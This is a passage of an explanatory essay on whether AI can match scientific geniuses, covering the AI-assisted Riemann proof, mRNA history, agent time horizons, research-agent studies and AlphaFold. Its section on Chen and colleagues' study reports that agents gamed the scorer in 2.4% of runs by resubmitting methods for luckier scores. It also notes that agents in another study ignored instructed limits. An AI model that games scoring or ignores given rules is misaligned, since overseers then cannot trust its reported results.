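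Nearly all of the world's academic physicists in 1900, who numbered only about a thousand, also failed the Einstein test. A model that fails it might still be as good as a strong physicist of the period, although it would not have matched the best.

Success would also be hard to interpret. Later knowledge can leak into the training data through a modern preface to an old book, or a reprint that a library catalog lists under the original date. It can also leak in when researchers use a current model to write the examples that teach the historical one to answer questions. The prompt can give away most of the answer, for example by asking about a man who falls off a roof. And if researchers collect 10,000 answers and search them for anything that resembles relativity, they are using their own knowledge of the theory to pick out the right one.

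A graded test would be more useful than a single pass or fail. Researchers could give one copy of the model all of Einstein's principles and ask for the equations. They could tell a second copy only that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, and give a third only a library. Zahavy's argument implies that a capable model would succeed with the principles and fail without them, which an experiment could refute.

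### A proof without an explanation

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids the leakage problem, because there was no earlier proof for Claude to have read. Tao had expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so it should also have been a good test of concept formation. But nobody, including Alpöge, understood its 17 million lines of code. Buzzard, who helped verify it, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is."

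Tao (2026) anticipated this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August. He explains that counting solved problems used to be a reasonable measure of progress because someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique too. Other people learned the technique, and it ended up in textbooks and other fields. AI can produce the solution without any of these other results. Tao therefore describes a longer process, in which mathematicians also verify the proof, explain it, digest it, and absorb it into the standard theory of the field. He considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and it also produced much of the material AI systems learned from.

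He adds that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader which part was difficult. As a student, Tao learned how the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers. An AI-written text can make the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy.

In a lecture at Caltech on October 9, reported by The Indian Express, Tao went further and compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate but aren't places to go. He said people learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final answer, so reaching the answer too quickly may prevent them from finding other ideas on the way. This is plausible for problems that many people are working on, but less convincing for problems that had been stuck for decades, where an answer can also show people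 where to look.

Mathematicians disagreed sharply over whether Alpöge should have released a proof he couldn't explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford University told the New York Times that the release was "frankly completely outrageous", Hindustan Times reports. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called it "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Conrad had a particular reason to be upset, since he had spent months checking Masullo's rival proof, which used no AI (Ravi Vakil, *Hurried Announcement*, 2026). But his objection doesn't depend on that, because most mathematicians share the norm he was defending.

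Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, sided with Alpöge, although he tells his own students that understanding is the goal. According to Hindustan Times, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the volume with the proof in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. In his blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he says that AI-assisted proof is a new kind of intellectual achievement and that today's squabbles over credit will soon seem peculiar.

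James Maynard, a Fields medalist at the University of Oxford, was almost certain that the proof was right but told the New York Times that "we really wanted to know why it was true." Few people had doubted the hypothesis, so learning that it is true adds little by itself. Mathematicians had hoped for an explanation they could use elsewhere.

Alpöge agrees that he hasn't supplied it. He wrote on X that his code "is full of garbage" and that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", so any real difficulty in proving it shows that the way mathematicians set things up is "just dumb at the moment". If he's right, the concepts that would make the hypothesis easy don't exist yet, and he and Claude produced their proof without them.

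Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" of a result the kind of credit they have given for a proof. This would reward the later stages of Tao's process, but it would be hard to administer because judging an explanation takes longer than running a proof checker.

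### What mathematicians have extracted so far

The length of the code is a poor measure of how many new ideas it contains. In September, Anthropic said Claude had translated Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 13 million lines, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, which was already well understood. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a community project found that the final argument for the Riemann hypothesis takes up 6.6% of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which are established theories that nobody had put into Lean.

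*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument and reduces it to three steps. They concern sums over the primes such as

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract what it would be if the primes were perfectly regular, so $G(y)$ measures their irregularity. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of a small constant. At $y$ = 1,000,000 that is a margin of 46, although the term $y \log y$ is nearly 14 million.

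The proof first shows that certain combinations of such sums never rise much above $\sqrt{y}$ over long stretches of large values of $y$. It then uses this limit to rule out zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for instance, would add a wave to $G(y)$ whose height grows like $y^{0.6}$. At $y = 10^{20}$, $\sqrt{y}$ is $10^{10}$ and $y^{0.6}$ is $10^{12}$, so the wave would eventually exceed the limit. A known symmetry pairs every zero on one side of the line with one on the other, so there are no zeros to the left of the line either.

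The second and third steps use well-understood methods. All the difficulty is in the first, which relies on the chains of theta lifts that Claude and Alpöge developed and on several large modern theories. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea that Rubinstein found when he broke the argument into 15 steps, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest illustration, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{100}$ but smaller than $2^{100}$ in size has to be zero. Rubinstein's account also describes an unexpected connection between the distribution of primes, theta functions and a special family of elliptic curves, which are curves defined by certain cubic equations.

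The longer accounts are still unfinished or unreviewed. Rubinstein wrote the second version of his with help from three AI systems. It runs to 265 pages, and Techno-Science reports that it lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz lists two others, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that also relied heavily on AI and that no independent mathematician has fully reviewed.

So the proof appears to contain a new connection, one of the two things Tao said a proof would need. It's less clear whether it contains a new type of mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought Alpöge's proof had "completely different ingredients". Maynard said it was too early to tell how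 much of Alpöge's proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

The October release supports the same conclusion. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, credits OpenAI's papers with "some tremendous ideas", although he calls the papers atrociously written. He says they made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. He argues that even solving all of those problems would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

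The 2026 proofs appear to be extraordinary feats of combination and exploration, but nobody has yet identified a transformation in them. Human proofs of famous theorems are often like this. In 1824 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later the French mathematician Évariste Galois explained which equations do have such solutions by studying the symmetries among their roots. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Abel was still one of the rare few, so a system can match some of them without transforming a field as Galois did.

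A new concept proves useful when people apply it to other problems, and there is one early sign of this. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the code passed an outside check the next day, but that it assumes three earlier theorems as axioms and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. Because the extension covers close relatives of the original problem, it is better evidence that the method is flexible than that it is a new way of thinking.

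AI systems may also help form new concepts. To shorten the Riemann proof, Sernau and Claude expanded all the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the boundaries between the old definitions, and then reorganized it under new ones. Some parts needed new arguments. ITHome reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation while people gave direction. Choosing definitions that shorten an argument is a modest form of concept formation. However, some of the reduction in length came from removing repetition, and no mathematician had yet read the whole result.

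Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Mathematicians may take a long time to recognize an insightful definition. Galois died in 1832, but his main paper was not published until 1846, and the first full textbook treatment of his ideas came out in 1870.

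## Carrying work through to a tested and accepted result

Galois's ideas reached the textbooks because other mathematicians published his papers, filled in the gaps and taught the theory. Outside mathematics, an idea usually needs even more work before it counts as progress. An idea about cells or materials, for example, also needs experiments, which require money from people who may prefer to fund something else.

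### Three decades from idea to vaccine

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist, shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work that made mRNA vaccines possible. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. Around 1990 Karikó, then at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to put laboratory-made mRNA into patients' cells so that the cells would make a protein the patient needed. Others had the same idea, but few kept working on it. Funders repeatedly turned down her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

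The main obstacle was that synthetic mRNA caused inflammation. Karikó and Drew Weissman, an immunologist, found that immune cells reacted to it as they would to an infection. But another kind of RNA, transfer RNA, caused hardly any reaction. Many of its building blocks carry small chemical modifications, so Karikó and Weissman made RNA with various modifications and tested each version on immune cells. Replacing one building block, uridine, with a close relative called pseudouridine greatly reduced the reaction. They later found that cells also make much more protein from the modified mRNA.

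*Nature* rejected their paper as an incremental contribution, and few scientists noticed it when *Immunity* published it in 2005. Other people worked out how to get the fragile molecule into cells by enclosing it in tiny droplets of fat. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech, the German company Karikó had joined, tested a Covid-19 vaccine on more than 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Regulators began approving it within weeks.

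Without her persistence, Karikó would have achieved very little with the idea. Persistence like hers is easy to overrate, though, because we rarely hear about stubborn scientists whose ideas failed. To replace someone like her, an AI system has to keep working for a long time and use its failures to decide what to try next.

### How long agents work without help

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate:

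$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $\beta$ is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) published horizon estimates of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A later correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

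Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, was "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic describes this as how long the model could work, which is easy to misread because the 16 hours are how long the tasks take people. A model may finish them much faster.

The measure also becomes unreliable at about this level. A METR (2026) progress report says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so there is little data on longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model long after its release, or never. The models behind the mathematical results of late 2026 could therefore have time horizons well above the published figure.

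Even a long horizon is much shorter than a scientific career. If $\beta$ is 0.86, a model succeeds at 80% of tasks one-fifth as long as its horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, it would then succeed at 20% of tasks that take a person 80 hours, and at 1.5% of those that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. No test has tasks that long, so the second figure only illustrates how quickly success falls as tasks get longer than the horizon. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while nobody could have written a scoring program for Karikó's project in 1990.

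On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

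The intern still needs a lot of help. The Rundown AI reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose that of 100 tasks of that length, 45 succeed, 15 fail and 40 are uncertain. The chart would show a success rate of 75%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Since people intervened in more than half of the successes, agents would have completed at most 22 of the 45 known successes without help. OpenAI also counts the workdays its agents put in, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

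Anthropic announced on September 17 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, so the December figure may be much higher. None of the work reached AL5, where AI would also find the problem and put the solution into use.

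Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. The share can also rise without people doing any less if agents take on many small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but outsiders can't check it yet. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

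### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can carry a project through. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' papers by the conference's standards.

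One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles the data it was prepared for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. People had to fix one software bug, but the agents did all the other engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent found the cause and repaired them.

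The original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow, and dense writing.

The agents had abandoned their good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to detecting changed data, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second agent's paper, called this "a huge leap".

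The tests that ruled out the early ideas were too small to justify rejecting them. Suppose a new method is right 60% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time. In a test with 20 cases, the method needs at least 15 right answers to beat guessing by the usual statistical standard, and it would fall short about seven times in eight. An agent that tested six such methods would have a 45% chance of rejecting all six.

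Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Karikó and Weissman had used a failed experiment to work out what to change, but the agents responded to their failed experiments by dropping claims. Both agents could have started again, since they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

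Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. There was no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a paper look better.

The test covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organizers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. There was also no human comparison. An outside researcher with the same question and six days might well have failed too, since NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of the papers people submit. Still, the scores are low enough to show that these agents were not close to replacing the papers' authors, let alone the best people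 in the field.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the same summer, seems to contradict this. In the study, agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten bad behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Five agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

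For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the fraction closed across several benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 0.5 of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 0.5, while closing 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gives 0.3. For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

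Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviors. The researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

But the human researchers ran no experiments. Each submitted a written idea, and the team implemented it once without letting them revise it. For three of the seven behaviors, no human idea produced any improvement without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents could beat the humans on those three with even a small improvement that avoided such damage.

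The agents also had about 150 scored methods per behavior, compared with four or five human ideas. If the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the best of four or five. The agents could therefore have won without having better ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods at about $4 an hour, and people refine what the agents find.

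The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, most likely because Chen and colleagues' agents had a checker that scored every attempt, so they could see whether they were getting closer. The agents in the other study had only written criticism, which they had to interpret. Even with the checker, agents cheated in 2.4% of Chen and colleagues' 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

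### Remembering what a project has taught

A person who works on a problem for a year gets better at it, but a language model doesn't, because its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Each word the model writes depends on those weights and on its context, the text of the current session. If it discovers that a method fails, the discovery affects its later work only while some record of it is in the context. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after the original training, would remove this limit.

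A longer context helps to some extent. A context of one million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, enough for several long books. But the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would fill 130,000 contexts of that size. When a context fills up, software usually replaces the older text with a summary that omits details. Kirgis and colleagues blame this for some of their agents' failures to follow instructions. The agents acknowledged the rules on page limits and exploration time early on but later ignored them.

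Agents can also write notes for their future sessions. In Chen and colleagues' study, every attempt began with a fresh session, and the agent used a file to see what it had tried and how well it had scored. The agents could also read one another's code. With these aids, their best scores rose steadily over two days.

Notes did not help in a different test, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that Kirgis and colleagues cite. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down lessons after each game, but they had not improved after 30 games. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can see from a list of methods and scores exactly what to avoid and what to build on. It is much harder to put into words a good player's sense of which positions are dangerous, or a good chemist's sense of which failed experiments deserve another try.

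Retraining changes a model's weights, and it can take little data. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released version's scores on the ten behaviors. Training a model on the lessons of a research project is harder, because someone has to decide which lessons were correct, and training on a narrow set of examples can damage the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

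If developers solve these problems, AI systems will have an advantage that no person has, because every copy of a retrained model will immediately have the experience it was retrained on. Karikó could pass on her experience only slowly, to the few people who worked with her.

### From the computer to the laboratory bench

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, shows how much a system can achieve with only one task and plenty of data. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units in its chain. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because positions that tend to change together probably touch when the protein folds. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures uses this evidence to calculate coordinates.

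In 2020 the organizers of CASP, a regular contest in protein structure prediction, tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Their main score is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured position, $P_2$ the percentage within two, and so on. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as accurate as many laboratory measurements. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

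AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than anyone, but it can't choose a protein worth studying or use the result. Biologists use it as an instrument. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, led a search for unknown relatives of Cas13, a CRISPR enzyme. Biologists usually search for enzymes with similar amino acid sequences, as the Innovative Genomics Institute explains, but sequences can change beyond recognition while the shape stays much the same. Her team searched AlphaFold's predicted shapes instead and found enzymes that earlier searches had missed. The team has also used AI to design an enzyme that doesn't exist in nature. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that it binds to and cuts DNA, as intended.

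Language models can also propose the hypothesis. In early 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain fragments of DNA spread between distant species of bacteria. After two days, its top answer was that the fragments borrow tails from different viruses, which let them enter different hosts. His team had reached the same conclusion after years of work but had not published it. However, the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team about how these fragments steal virus tails, so it only had to take the last step. It also produced only the hypothesis, while the team had spent most of its years finding and testing one.

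Robin, a system the nonprofit FutureHouse announced in May 2025, covered more of the process. It proposed treating a common cause of blindness by helping cells in the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analyzed the results and used them to suggest a second round of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, worked better than those in the first round. Robin learned from an experiment as a scientist does, but a result in cultured cells is still a long way from a treatment for patients.

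The most disputed case began on September 23, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, and narrowed them to 20 that seemed worth a closer look.

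One agent noticed an unusual reverse transcriptase next to a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA and a gene for a second, unknown protein. Biologists first noticed CRISPR because of a similar arrangement of repeats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people carried out all the laboratory experiments.

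Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He says his group identified the repeats and the second protein more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field had known about the work for years.

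Mestre had also used Claude throughout and given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the enzymes. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Using a model does not change its weights, so Claude could have retained his sessions only through training. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that his work contributed.

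His own argument is that the agents were suspiciously quick to find something rare and hard to spot. But 950 agents working for 21 hours add up to nearly 20,000 hours, about ten working years for one person. He also points out that Claude checked its idea against the same 2022 experiment his group had used. That experiment recorded the RNA of these viruses, so it was an obvious place to look, and he accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so Claude may also have had a legitimate source for the enzymes, though probably not for the repeats. An outside audit of the training data and the agents' logs could settle most of these questions.

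If Mestre is right about the dates, the finding was not historically new, whether or not Claude had help. It could still have been personally new, in Boden's sense. An agent that independently repeated an expert's unpublished discovery would have done something impressive, matching a good specialist on one step of the work.

The new system has yet to go through the steps that made CRISPR important, and nobody knows yet what it does. Bonnie Berger, who leads a computational biology group at MIT, says in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists find interesting patterns in DNA fairly often, and that the bottleneck is working out their function. Researchers first saw CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and needed about 20 years to understand them. Britain approved the first medicine based on CRISPR in 2023. Agents might shorten the analysis, but cells still take days to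 grow and a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

### Where genius would be most useful

*Genius on Demand* (2025), by University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, considers what would happen if AI could do the work of rare geniuses. Their model has two kinds of knowledge workers. Routine workers apply existing knowledge and are more likely to be wrong when a question is unlike those with known answers. Geniuses create new knowledge, at a cost that rises the further a question is from what people already know.

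To see why distance matters, imagine questions along a line, with answers that drift at random from one question to the next. At a distance $d$ beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty (measured as a variance) is $d$. Between two known answers that are $L$ apart, it is only

$$\frac{d\,(L-d)}{L}$$

because there is information on both sides. Five steps beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty is 5, while halfway between two answers that are ten steps apart, it is 2.5. A routine worker can make a decent guess in the gap, so a scarce genius is more useful beyond the edge of a field.

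AI that can only apply existing knowledge would compete with routine workers for questions close to known answers. AI geniuses would take on many of the harder questions, and human geniuses would move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that AI displaces routine workers and pushes human experts toward the unexplored parts of their fields.

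This follows from comparative advantage. Suppose a nearby question takes a human genius one month and an AI genius two months. A distant question takes the human 12 months and the AI 60. Each month of the human's time saves two months of AI work on the nearby question and five on the distant one. So the human should take the distant question, even though the human is faster at both.

In the model, AI's disadvantage grows with a question's distance from existing knowledge, but the evidence for this assumption is mixed. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their most ambitious ideas for safer ones. But Claude did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which seemed as distant as any question in mathematics. The difference may be that Lean could check the proof, whereas nothing could check the agents' papers automatically. If so, human geniuses would be most useful on questions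 whose answers are hard to check, including some close to existing knowledge.

Karikó's work is an example. Swapping one building block of RNA for a close relative was a short step from known chemistry, but most people saw its value only after 15 years and a pandemic. *Genius on Demand* is about the cost of creating knowledge, and much of the difficulty in her case came afterwards. Another paper by the same economists, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also summarizes, fits the trials of whole projects better. In that model, AI replaces the effort and skill of implementing an idea, while the human ability to see what can be improved becomes more valuable.

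Most exceptional scientists start as junior researchers and spend years on routine work, much of which agents can now do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that displacing people early in their careers could keep them from acquiring expertise, and cites a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the gap at 19%. These figures cover many occupations and don't show what is happening to young scientists. But if laboratories stop hiring people for work that an agent does for $4 an hour, fewer beginners will get the practice they need to become scientists like Karikó.
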